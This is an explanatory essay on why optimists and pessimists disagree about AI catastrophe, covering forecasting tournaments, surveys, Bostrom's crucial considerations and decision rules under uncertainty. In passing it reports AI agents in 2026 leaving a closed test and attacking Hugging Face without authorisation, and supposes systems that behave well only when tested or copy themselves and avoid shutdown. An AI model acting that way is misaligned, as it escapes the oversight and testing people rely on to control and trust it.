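Optimists and pessimists about AI may disagree about present facts, such as whether today's systems deceive their users, or about forecasts, such as when superintelligence will arrive. They may disagree about causes, such as whether a system with badly chosen goals would kill people. They may also define "catastrophe" differently, or hold different values, such as how much they care about people not yet born. Researchers can check present facts now and forecasts later, and they can test some causal claims by experiment. But no experiment will show how much unborn people matter, so if the dispute is mainly about values, more research on AI will do little to end it.

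### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls eleven of them "sceptics". In an earlier tournament, the sceptics had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. Nine of them were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. The other eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this group to put the risk above 10 per cent.

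For eight weeks the participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
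| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not have counted.

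Even the small narrowing of the gap had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts of the risk, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2 per cent and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4 per cent, so the two groups still didn't overlap.

In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They also didn't disagree about whether AI would outperform people this century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.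 These are all forecasts or causal claims.

The two groups' thousand-year figures are much closer, partly because "severe harm" included a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being as well as extinction. The longer period also narrowed the gap, because the concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole thousand years. So the sceptics weren't confident that AI would be harmless, but they thought much of the danger was further off. The timing still matters for deciding when to build, since a danger that arrives in 2400 leaves centuries for safety research.

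The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. This last disagreement isn't specific to AI, and it makes the others harder to settle because the two sides disagree about what counts as good evidence.

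### What would change their minds?

The organisers asked everyone to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good one. A participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent thinks that some event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7 per cent. These figures have to fit together, because her present estimate should equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities:

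0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

Her estimate would move by about 19 points in the first case and 5 in the second, a weighted average of 7.5, but she would still be far from certain in either case. On the researchers' measure, the answer is about 5 per cent as informative as an infallible oracle that told her whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The median concerned participant's best question scored about the same, and the median sceptic's scored nearly twice as high, although sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

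One of the real questions, with almost the same numbers as the example, was whether respected alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would change their minds about the risk. The median concerned participant gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the group's median estimate of catastrophe would be 6 per cent if it happened and 32 per cent if it didn't. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Each group was looking to its own experts, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat a change of mind among those experts as a sign of new evidence, and not simply conform.

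The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer should shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25 per cent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 per cent. The finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to only 1 per cent.

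The expected change is small partly because the sceptics were so confident. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If she thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that she would soon say 1 per cent, her estimate today should already be above 0.1 per cent. Evidence that the sceptics thought very unlikely could still change their minds a great deal. The METR question stays open until 2030, but Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts a clearly relevant event: in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a closed test and attacked the company Hugging Face.

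Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median participant in either group would not change their estimate of the risk on learning whether AI would push American economic growth above 4 per cent by 2030, or whether it would write published review articles and popular apps by itself. People who cite such achievements when arguing about AI may therefore be debating something that neither side thinks important to the risk.

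Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a later version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in *Risk Analysis*. Nearly all of the cruxes resolve in 2030, so it is too early to say which group forecast them better. But in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament in which it found the sceptics. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress on four benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated it more. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that AI actually made, compared with 24.6 per cent from domain experts.

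That counts against the sceptics' expectation that AI will take a long time to overtake people. It counts less against their other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so we can't yet tell from these results whose estimate of the risk of extinction to trust.

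### Forecast, cause, definition or value?

The participants in 2023 were few, and the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a larger group by analysing long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI, along with the premises supporting each one. The models also supplied premises that an argument needed but the speaker hadn't stated. They then labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value.

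On existential risk, the guests drew 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified 82 per cent of these pairs as inconsistent. They then looked for the premises that clashed. They labelled a clash a "root" disagreement if it didn't depend on any other, and "derivative" if it would disappear once a root was settled.

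The AI researcher Yann LeCun says that people can manage the dangers of AI through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, says that controlling superintelligence forever is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software that never has a bug. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. The models identified three root disagreements between them. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether many friendly AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third, which the models classed as factual, is whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies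 applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

The table gives the results for existential risk. The shares for definitions are what remains after the other four.

| Type of disagreement | What might settle it | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | research and critical tests | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | evidence that builds up over time | 10.7% | 25.7% |
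| Present or past fact | collecting data | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | negotiation, or presenting the issue differently | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | explaining what each side means | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Guests state many facts but dispute relatively few. Forecasts make up a tenth of their claims but a quarter of their root disagreements. The debate over jobs is similar, except that forecasts account for nearly half of the root disagreements. In the debate over AI companions, about a third of the disagreements concern values. Optimists point to measured reductions in loneliness, while pessimists doubt that a relationship with a machine is the kind of good anyone should measure. That debate is small, so its larger share of disagreements about values could be due to chance.

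There are good reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution. All the speakers were guests on one podcast, whose host chose them and tends to ask about science and technology. The analysis can also pair an optimist from 2018 with a pessimist from 2026, and some of their disagreement may reflect what happened in between. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. This is good evidence that the guests made those arguments, but weaker evidence that the models classified their disagreements correctly. For instance, LeCun and Yampolskiy probably agree about the history of countermeasures. They disagree about whether the pattern will continue, which could just as well be classified as a disagreement about a forecast.

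Values are also easy to miss, because speakers left 42.5 per cent of value premises in this material unstated, compared with 5 per cent of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated premises, and that the Forecasting Research Institute reached the same result by a different method, long debates.

Both replies have some force, but both studies asked how dangerous AI is, not whether people should build it. People arguing about a probability will naturally talk about causes and forecasts, and values become more prominent when they argue about what to do. In the podcast study, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are causal, but the other two are about whether the transition is desirable and whether it calls for urgent action even if people benefit on average. So the low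 share for values doesn't show that optimists and pessimists would reach the same verdict on advanced AI if they agreed about the risk.

### Good or bad on balance?

People who agree about the risk of extinction can still disagree about whether AI will do more good than harm, so a few surveys ask researchers about its overall effect. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad.

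Nearly 40 per cent of the same researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Only 29 per cent expected a bad result, so at least roughly one in ten wanted a slowdown without expecting AI to be bad overall. Sandle (2026) apparently describes the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. If so, that group is at least one in five. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a person can expect AI to turn out well and still think it would turn out better if it came later.

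In the 2023 round of a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. A researcher who gave a good outcome a 90 per cent chance and extinction a 10 per cent chance would count as an optimist in this survey. She might still support a ban, because the classification is based on which outcome she thinks is more likely, not on how much she thinks each one matters.

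The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 per cent. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

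Estimates of AI risk can depend mainly on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event about AI risk, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 per cent. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference.

The definition of a catastrophe matters too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and that is far less serious than extinction. The experts also rated only harms, so we can't tell from their answers what they think of AI on balance.

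Public polls show a similar gap. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 53 per cent of Americans told the polling company YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, while 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. These answers are consistent, because a chatbot can be useful today even if its successors are deadly. By September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Neither poll asked people to weigh the dangers of advanced AI against its benefits.

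### Does the gap change the verdict?

Several sceptics in the 2023 project denied that their low forecasts meant they were unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. If that is right, the two sides could agree on a policy while still disagreeing about the probability.

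Whether launching superintelligence is right depends on how one weighs the risk. The next table uses two values, 1 and 25 per cent, for the chance that launching it today would kill everyone. In Bostrom's and Binder's models, this risk falls by 5 per cent a year, and Binder's also includes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Jones's model involves a single choice and uses a utility function with a curvature of 2.

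| Way of deciding | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: life expectancy of people now alive | launch now | launch now |
| Binder: humanity's survival | launch now | wait about 50 years |
| Jones: AI brings 10% growth | accept | refuse |
| Jones: AI also halves the death rate | accept | accept |
| Russell: at most a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction | refuse | refuse |

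The sceptic is right about three of the five rows, where the same policy suits both probabilities. But in two of those three, that policy is to go ahead, even though he called both risks too high. The probability matters a great deal to someone who follows Binder's model, and to someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives. The median sceptic's actual forecast of 0.12 per cent gives the same results as 1 per cent.

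People who agree about the risk can also disagree because they hold different values. If the risk is 25 per cent, Bostrom's model and Binder's lead to conflicting conclusions about what to do, and no forecast or experiment would settle which model to follow.

Another problem with using anyone's forecast this way is that participants predicted what would happen by 2100, including how people would respond to the danger. Some sceptics gave low figures partly because they expected good safeguards, and three concerned participants lowered theirs when governments began to act. Such forecasts are therefore not evidence that safeguards are unnecessary. The decision whether to build AI now depends on the risk of building it now, which may be much higher than the risk people expect to face.

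Some measures appeal to both optimists and pessimists. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive AI self-improvement than those at the leading companies, and the group disagreed about timing. Yet almost all of them favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. They were split over "red lines", limits that regulators would forbid companies to cross. This is understandable, because an optimist loses little from transparency even if the danger turns out to be small, whereas a red line could delay the benefits of AI.

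## How can a new consideration reverse the answer?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, sceptics and concerned participants argued about questions that both groups already knew to ask. A verdict on advanced AI can also change when someone raises a consideration that everyone had missed. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, an Oxford talk, Bostrom (2014) calls an idea a "crucial consideration" if it would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts rather than merely adjust them. According to the EA Forum's *Crucial consideration*, he introduced the term in 2007, when he warned that our most careful attempts to improve the world "might well be pushing things further away from where they ought to be".

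Bostrom illustrates the idea with a hiker who is using a map and compass to fine-tune his direction, and working out how much drinking water he can pour away to lighten his load. He then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. He no longer has a reason to keep going the same way, but he has no reason to turn round either, because he has no idea which way is right.

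### Deliberation ladders

Crucial considerations can follow one another, each reversing the conclusion of the one before. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder, and his first example is about voting. It starts with the idea that you should vote to help the better candidate win. But one vote is very unlikely to make a difference, so you should do something more useful. But millions of lives depend on the result, so voting is worthwhile even if the chance of changing it is one in several million. But if the election is close enough for one vote to matter, either the candidates are about equally good or voters are poor judges of them, and you may be no better a judge than the rest. In his slides, Bostrom continues to a tenth step and leaves the eleventh blank.

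His second ladder is about whether to fund more research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. He says the same template could apply to other technologies that have both benefits and dangers. The table applies it to advanced AI, and the last column shows who has argued for each AI step or marks the step as an illustration.

| Step | Nanotechnology | Advanced AI | Source for the AI step |
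|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fund it, for medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Build it, for cures and growth | Amodei |
| 2 | Don't, because new weapons could end humanity | Don't, because people could lose control and die | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| 3 | Fund it, because irresponsible people will otherwise develop it | Build it, because less scrupulous developers will otherwise do so | Van Belle |
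| 4 | Don't, because responsible people are already ahead and more money only shortens the time to prepare | Slow down, because careful developers are already ahead | illustration |
| 5 | Fund it at once, because serious preparation starts only when a huge project does | Hurry, because safety research goes fastest once the system exists | Bostrom, 2026 |
| 6 | Don't, because superintelligence should come first and could remove the danger | Slow down, because people need more insight first | Bostrom, 2014 |
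| 7 | Don't oppose it, because scientists would stop cooperating | Don't oppose it, because AI companies would stop listening | illustration |

Bostrom takes the fifth nanotechnology step from Eric Drexler, an early advocate of the technology. A project that starts early has less advanced technology to build on, so it takes longer and leaves more time to prepare. This argument barely applies to AI now, because companies are already running huge projects to build it. The AI step therefore rests on a different premise.

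The reversals are less alarming than they look because the steps don't all concern the same question. In the AI column, only the first two bear on whether people should ever build advanced AI. The third is about who should build it, and the seventh is about what its critics should say in public. The fourth, fifth and sixth do conflict, since they give reasons for and against speed, but someone could weigh those three reasons together instead of treating the latest one as decisive.

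Bostrom thinks that ladders mostly trouble people who try to do what is best for everyone who will ever live. Billions of people have tried to lead long and happy lives, and others have learned from their mistakes, but nobody has experience of shaping the next billion years. Ordinary preferences also give less weight to very large numbers. Few parents, for example, would value raising a thousand children a thousand times as much as raising one. If Bostrom is right, someone who cares only about people now alive should meet fewer reversals than someone who cares about all future generations. But nobody has lived for 1,400 years either, so even someone with the narrower aim may be surprised.

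### How an added premise can remove a conclusion

In ordinary deductive logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. If all people are mortal and Socrates is a person, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else turns out to be true. In everyday reasoning, however, people often draw conclusions tentatively and take them back when they learn more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Monotonic Logic* calls this defeasible inference.

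In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty uses one form of this logic, default logic, to explain how reasons support actions. A default is a rule that leads from a premise to a conclusion unless something defeats it. Nair and Horty (2014) give an example in *The Logic of Reasons*. If you learn that Tweety is a bird, you may conclude that Tweety can fly. If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you should conclude that Tweety can't fly, because the rule about penguins has priority over the rule about birds.

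Three such rules could govern whether to launch an AI system. Rule 1 is to launch the system if it would find cures. Rule 2, which has priority over rule 1, is not to launch it if safety tests indicate it is dangerous. Rule 3 is to disregard rule 2 if the tests were faulty.

| What people know | Rules in force | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The system would find cures | 1 | launch |
| It would find cures, and the tests show danger | 1 and 2, with priority to 2 | don't launch |
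| It would find cures, the tests show danger, and the tests were faulty | 1, because 3 removes 2 | launch |

The verdict changes twice, even though people only add premises. The last premise, that the tests were faulty, is an undercutter. It removes the reason against launching without being a reason to launch, so the verdict favors launching.

One could reasonably object to the last row, because faulty tests are a reason to improve the tests, not to launch. Default logic gives that answer only if someone adds a fourth rule against launching a system without reliable tests and ranks it above the first. The logic shows how a verdict follows from rules and their priorities, but it can't supply the rules. Horty also lets people reason about priorities in the same tentative way, so they can learn that they ranked two reasons wrongly.

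### Reasons, undercutters, options and moral views

A consideration that reverses a verdict may simply be a new reason. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe an Australian conservationist who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She has thought of the possibility that the moth will ignore the cactus, but not of the possibility that it will eat native plants and become a pest itself. Once she thinks of this, she has a reason against releasing the moth, which she can weigh against her reason in favour. (In the 1920s Australians did release such a moth, and it destroyed the cactus. Some other imported species did not turn out so well.)

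An undercutter would instead give the conservationist less reason to expect the moth to help, without her learning anything bad about it. For example, she might learn that the only evidence that the moth eats prickly pear came from a cage that contained no other food.

She might also discover a new option, such as a chemical that harms only the cactus. Releasing the moth would then look needlessly risky, even though the moth is no more dangerous than before. Specialised medical tools could affect the case for advanced AI in the same way. Nair and Horty point out that people have to settle which options exclude each other before weighing the options. If people can have most of the cures without advanced AI, they don't have to choose between cures and safety.

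A new moral view can reverse the answer even if the facts and options stay the same. Someone who thinks a launch today carries a 10 per cent risk, falling by 5 per cent a year, would favour launching at once under Bostrom's way of counting but waiting about 32 years under Binder's.

### Can people predict how they will change their minds?

Someone who has watched the verdict reverse several times can't coherently be sure that the next argument will favour the other side. If she expects an argument she hasn't heard to make her less worried about AI, she should already be less worried, because her present estimate of the risk should equal the average of the estimates she might hold after hearing it.

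People who break this rule can lose money for certain. Suppose you think there is a 40 per cent chance that researchers will learn to control superintelligence by 2035, and you are sure that another year's reading will lower your estimate to 30 per cent. You would now pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if they succeed. A year later you would sell it for $30, losing $10 whether or not the researchers succeed. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Steele and Stefánsson construct a more general one for people who aren't sure what their later estimate will be.

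The rule allows large changes of mind, as long as nobody can predict their direction. You might think that a launch has a 50 per cent chance of turning out well, and be certain that the next important argument will change your estimate to either 20 or 80 per cent. If you think these are equally likely, the average of your possible later estimates is still 50 per cent.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule can apply even to possibilities you can't yet describe. In their example, you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You give sunshine a 40 per cent chance and cloud a 40 per cent chance, and you leave 20 per cent for weather you haven't thought of. If you later think of mist, you shouldn't expect that to raise or lower the 20 per cent. Your later self will differ from you only in being aware of more, so if you knew what she would think, you ought to think it already.

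This argument works only if you can list the estimates you might hold later, and if becoming aware of more is the only thing that happens to you in the meantime. A mind-altering drug would break the second condition, and so would an experience that changed your whole outlook. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that engineering the planet's climate might change humanity's values that much. Living alongside superintelligent systems seems at least as likely to do so.

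The rule doesn't protect people against possibilities they don't suspect. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers did not consider that burning coal would change the climate, so they had no expectation about how this would affect them. The discovery gave them one more reason for what they had already done, which shows that even a very large new consideration need not reverse a decision.

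People also have no general rule for how to change their beliefs after a surprise of this kind. The obvious rule is to make room for the new possibility and keep the old probabilities in the same proportion to one another. This often works, but Steele and Stefánsson deny that it always does. It works if you are wondering whether to rent a flat and realise that the landlord might sell it, because that gives you no reason to revise your view on whether the neighbours are noisy. AI gives an example where the rule can fail. Suppose developers think that a system is four times as likely to be safe as unsafe, because it has behaved well in every test. Then someone suggests that it may recognise tests and behave well only during them. An unsafe system of that kind would fit all their evidence, so they could reasonably decide that four to one is too optimistic.

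People can at least leave room for surprises. Steele and Stefánsson would add "something else" to the list of possible outcomes and give it a probability and a value. Suppose the outcomes people can describe have a combined probability of 90 per cent, and launching is better than waiting by 10 points on average across them but worse by 100 points on average across the rest. Waiting is then better by one point overall, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, even though launching is better on average in the cases people have thought of.

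It is hard to estimate how bad the unknown outcomes of AI would be. The economists Karni and Vierø suggest that such an estimate expresses little more than how much someone likes being surprised. Steele and Stefánsson reply that past surprises give some guidance, but these can support either pessimism or optimism. Early industrialists didn't foresee that their methods would change the climate. In the late 1960s, when scientists first sent information between computers the size of small houses, hardly anyone foresaw that people would one day carry access to most of human knowledge in their pockets. Waiting could also bring surprises, and we would have to estimate how bad those would be too.

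### Bostrom in 2014 and 2026

In 2014 Bostrom thought that AI should probably arrive a little later than it otherwise would. He also wanted slower progress in computer hardware, because very fast computers might let people build AI without understanding it. By 2026 he was arguing that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Clark quotes Bostrom's reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Häggström, who still finds things to admire in Bostrom, calls the 2026 paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

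Most of this apparent reversal comes from a change in whom Bostrom counts. His rule of thumb in 2014 was to maximise the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, whereas in the 2026 paper he considers only people who already exist. The 2014 slides include a remark by a blog commenter who wanted technology to advance quickly in order to live to see more of it, whether or not that was better for the world. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom works out what follows from extending that wish to everyone now alive, which makes it much less selfish.

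Some of his advice has hardly changed. In 2014 he hoped the leading AI project would be years ahead of its rivals, so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures. In 2026 he still mostly favoured a short pause at that point. He also allowed in 2014 that people might want to try AI as soon as possible if something else, such as nanotechnology, was about to drive them extinct. If you count only existing people, ageing is that kind of threat, because it will kill all of them, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other.

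### The moral status of AI systems

Bostrom's 2014 list of possible crucial considerations also includes "subroutines", processes that run inside an AI system, such as the algorithms that learn from rewards. If these have some moral status, they could matter enormously because there may be so many of them. Suppose each run counted for a millionth as much as a day of human life. A trillion runs a day would then matter as much as a million people, and ten thousand trillion as much as ten billion people, more than are alive today. The millionth is only an illustration, and the true figure could be zero.

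Even a reliable figure wouldn't show whether these processes count for or against building AI. The EA Forum entry describes a similar problem about eating meat. Someone becomes a vegan because farm animals suffer. She then reflects that these animals would never have lived without farming, and starts eating meat again. Later she concludes that their lives contain more suffering than happiness, and goes back to being a vegan. A person who thinks AI systems can suffer could similarly oppose building them, then favour it because it creates new lives, then oppose it again because she expects those lives to be bad.

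Bostrom calls an idea like this a "crucial consideration component", meaning that it looks important but has no clear effect on the verdict until people find another piece of the argument. For AI systems, the missing piece is a way to tell whether they feel anything and, if so, whether their lives are good.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test acted on outside systems without authorisation, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Pessimists can treat such cases as the kind of real demonstration that sceptics asked for in 2023. They can also treat them as an undercutter, because developers' testing of systems in isolation before release is less reassuring to the public if systems can escape that isolation.

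Optimists can reply that these agents were far from superintelligent, that people survived the failure, and that engineers can learn from it. An attack on one company also doesn't show that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In 2023, a finding that one could do so seemed most likely to bring the two groups closer together.

How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely they were if superintelligence would be deadly than if it would not. Suppose they were twice as likely. The table shows the effect on three people who follow Binder's model, assuming that the risk from AI falls by 5 per cent a year and that the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent. Under these assumptions, people should launch once the risk from AI falls to about 2 per cent.

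| Risk of launching today, before the incidents | Risk after the incidents | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | launch now | launch now |
| 1.5% | 3% | launch now | wait about 8 years |
| 10% | 18% | wait about 32 years | wait about 44 years |

The incidents are a crucial consideration only for the second person, who was already close to the dividing line. On Bostrom's model, with the same rate of progress, all three people would launch at once both before and after the incidents, because launching at once is best on that model whenever the risk is below about 32 per cent. Someone who thought such incidents were certain to happen whether or not superintelligence would be deadly should not change her estimate.

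### What to do about considerations nobody has found

Bostrom offers several partial remedies but no full answer. One is to avoid hasty action, especially if it is irreversible. This counts against launching superintelligence early, although deaths during a delay are irreversible too. Another is to fund more research to find missing considerations.

He also advises people to change their estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to warrant. His slides link this to "quiescence search", a method in computer chess. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by features such as how many pieces each side has left. If it stops just after its queen has taken a pawn, it may count the pawn as a gain and miss that the opponent can take the queen. So programmers make it keep looking until the exchange of pieces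 is over. Someone who has just heard a powerful argument about AI should likewise look for replies before acting on it. If she expects the replies to weaken the argument, she should already give it less weight, according to the rule about predictable changes of mind.

Another remedy is to lean towards nearer and more manageable aims. Bostrom imagines someone partly selfish and partly altruistic whose altruistic reasoning keeps reversing its conclusion. She might act on her selfish aims until that reasoning settles. His 2026 paper, with its narrower aim, fits this advice, whether or not he had it in mind. But effects on later generations matter just as much when they are hard to work out, so a person who takes this course may be ignoring most of what she cares about.

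Bostrom would also rather make humanity better at deliberating and more inclined to use its powers well than give it more power. To guide this work, he looks for "signposts", aims that people can easily recognise and have strong reason to think are good. His 2014 list included international cooperation and progress on controlling AI. Research on control suits nearly every step of the AI ladder because it helps whether people launch AI early or late. But even this signpost could mislead people if, as Binder fears, safer AI tempts selfish actors to launch too soon.

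### Does reconsideration ever end?

In one of Bostrom's examples, a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list so that people no longer have to enter each colleague's address. The list makes everyone there slightly more efficient, which might bring AI slightly closer, so she may have made the world worse in expectation. If a mailing list raises such questions, it is hard to see how anyone could finish thinking about superintelligence. A critic may conclude that people who take crucial considerations seriously will never do anything.

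But doing nothing is also a choice that an undiscovered argument could overturn, and AI companies won't stop work while others consider the question. The rule about predictable changes of mind also applies here. A person who expects more reversals but can't predict their direction has no reason to think another option is better than the one that looks best now. She may still have a reason to postpone an irreversible choice if she can learn more in the meantime.

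*Unawareness as a computational constraint* offers a way to decide when to stop thinking. It assumes that people tend to discover larger considerations before smaller ones. They could then estimate how much the remaining considerations might add up to, and stop once the chance that any of them would reverse the answer fell below a chosen level. For example, if the reasons found so far favour waiting by 10 points, and everything still undiscovered would probably add up to less than 4, more reflection would be unlikely to change the answer.

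This depends heavily on the assumption that the largest considerations usually come to light early, and the history of coal gives us reason to doubt it. Scientists discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the planet, but as Steele and Stefánsson note, this became fairly widely known only in the 1970s. By then people had been burning coal on a vast scale for generations without weighing one of the strongest reasons against it. One example can't refute a claim about what usually happens, and the largest considerations about AI for people now alive, which are cures and death, did come to light early. The assumption is harder to trust for someone who also cares about artificial minds, since nobody yet knows how much those minds matter or whether concern for them favours building AI. Even someone who has found every important consideration may have no idea how probable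 the outcomes are.

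## How should one decide when the probabilities are unknown?

Even after eight weeks of debate, the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Someone who respects both groups may decline to name a single figure, but still has to decide what to do. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives the example of slowing AI research. This might prevent extinction or hold back large improvements in millions of lives, and people may be unable to say how likely either result is.

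Suppose that a good outcome from advanced AI is worth 100 points, a catastrophe 0, and a future in which nobody ever builds it 60. Delay halves the risk of catastrophe but subtracts 10 points whatever the outcome. People know only that p, the risk of catastrophe from building now, is between 1 and 50 per cent. The expected value of building now (the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities) is 100 − 100p, and that of delay is 90 − 50p.

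| Option | If it goes well | If catastrophe follows | Expected value at 1% risk | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 99 | 80 | 50 |
| Delay | 90 | −10 | 89.5 | 80 | 65 |
| Never build | 60 | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Building now is best if the risk is below 20 per cent, and delay is best if it is higher. Never building would beat delay only if the risk of building now were above 60 per cent, which is outside the range.

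### Why not settle on one figure?

The orthodox advice is to choose one probability and then take the option with the highest expected value. But two ways of choosing the probability can both look neutral and give opposite answers. Someone might treat every figure from 1 to 50 per cent as equally likely. The average risk is then 25.5 per cent, and delay has the higher expected value, at about 77 against 75 for building now. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude might instead think the risk is as likely to lie between 1 and 5 per cent as between 10 and 50. If she spreads her probability evenly across orders of magnitude, the average risk is about 12.5 per cent, and building now has the higher expected value, at about 87 against 84 for delay.

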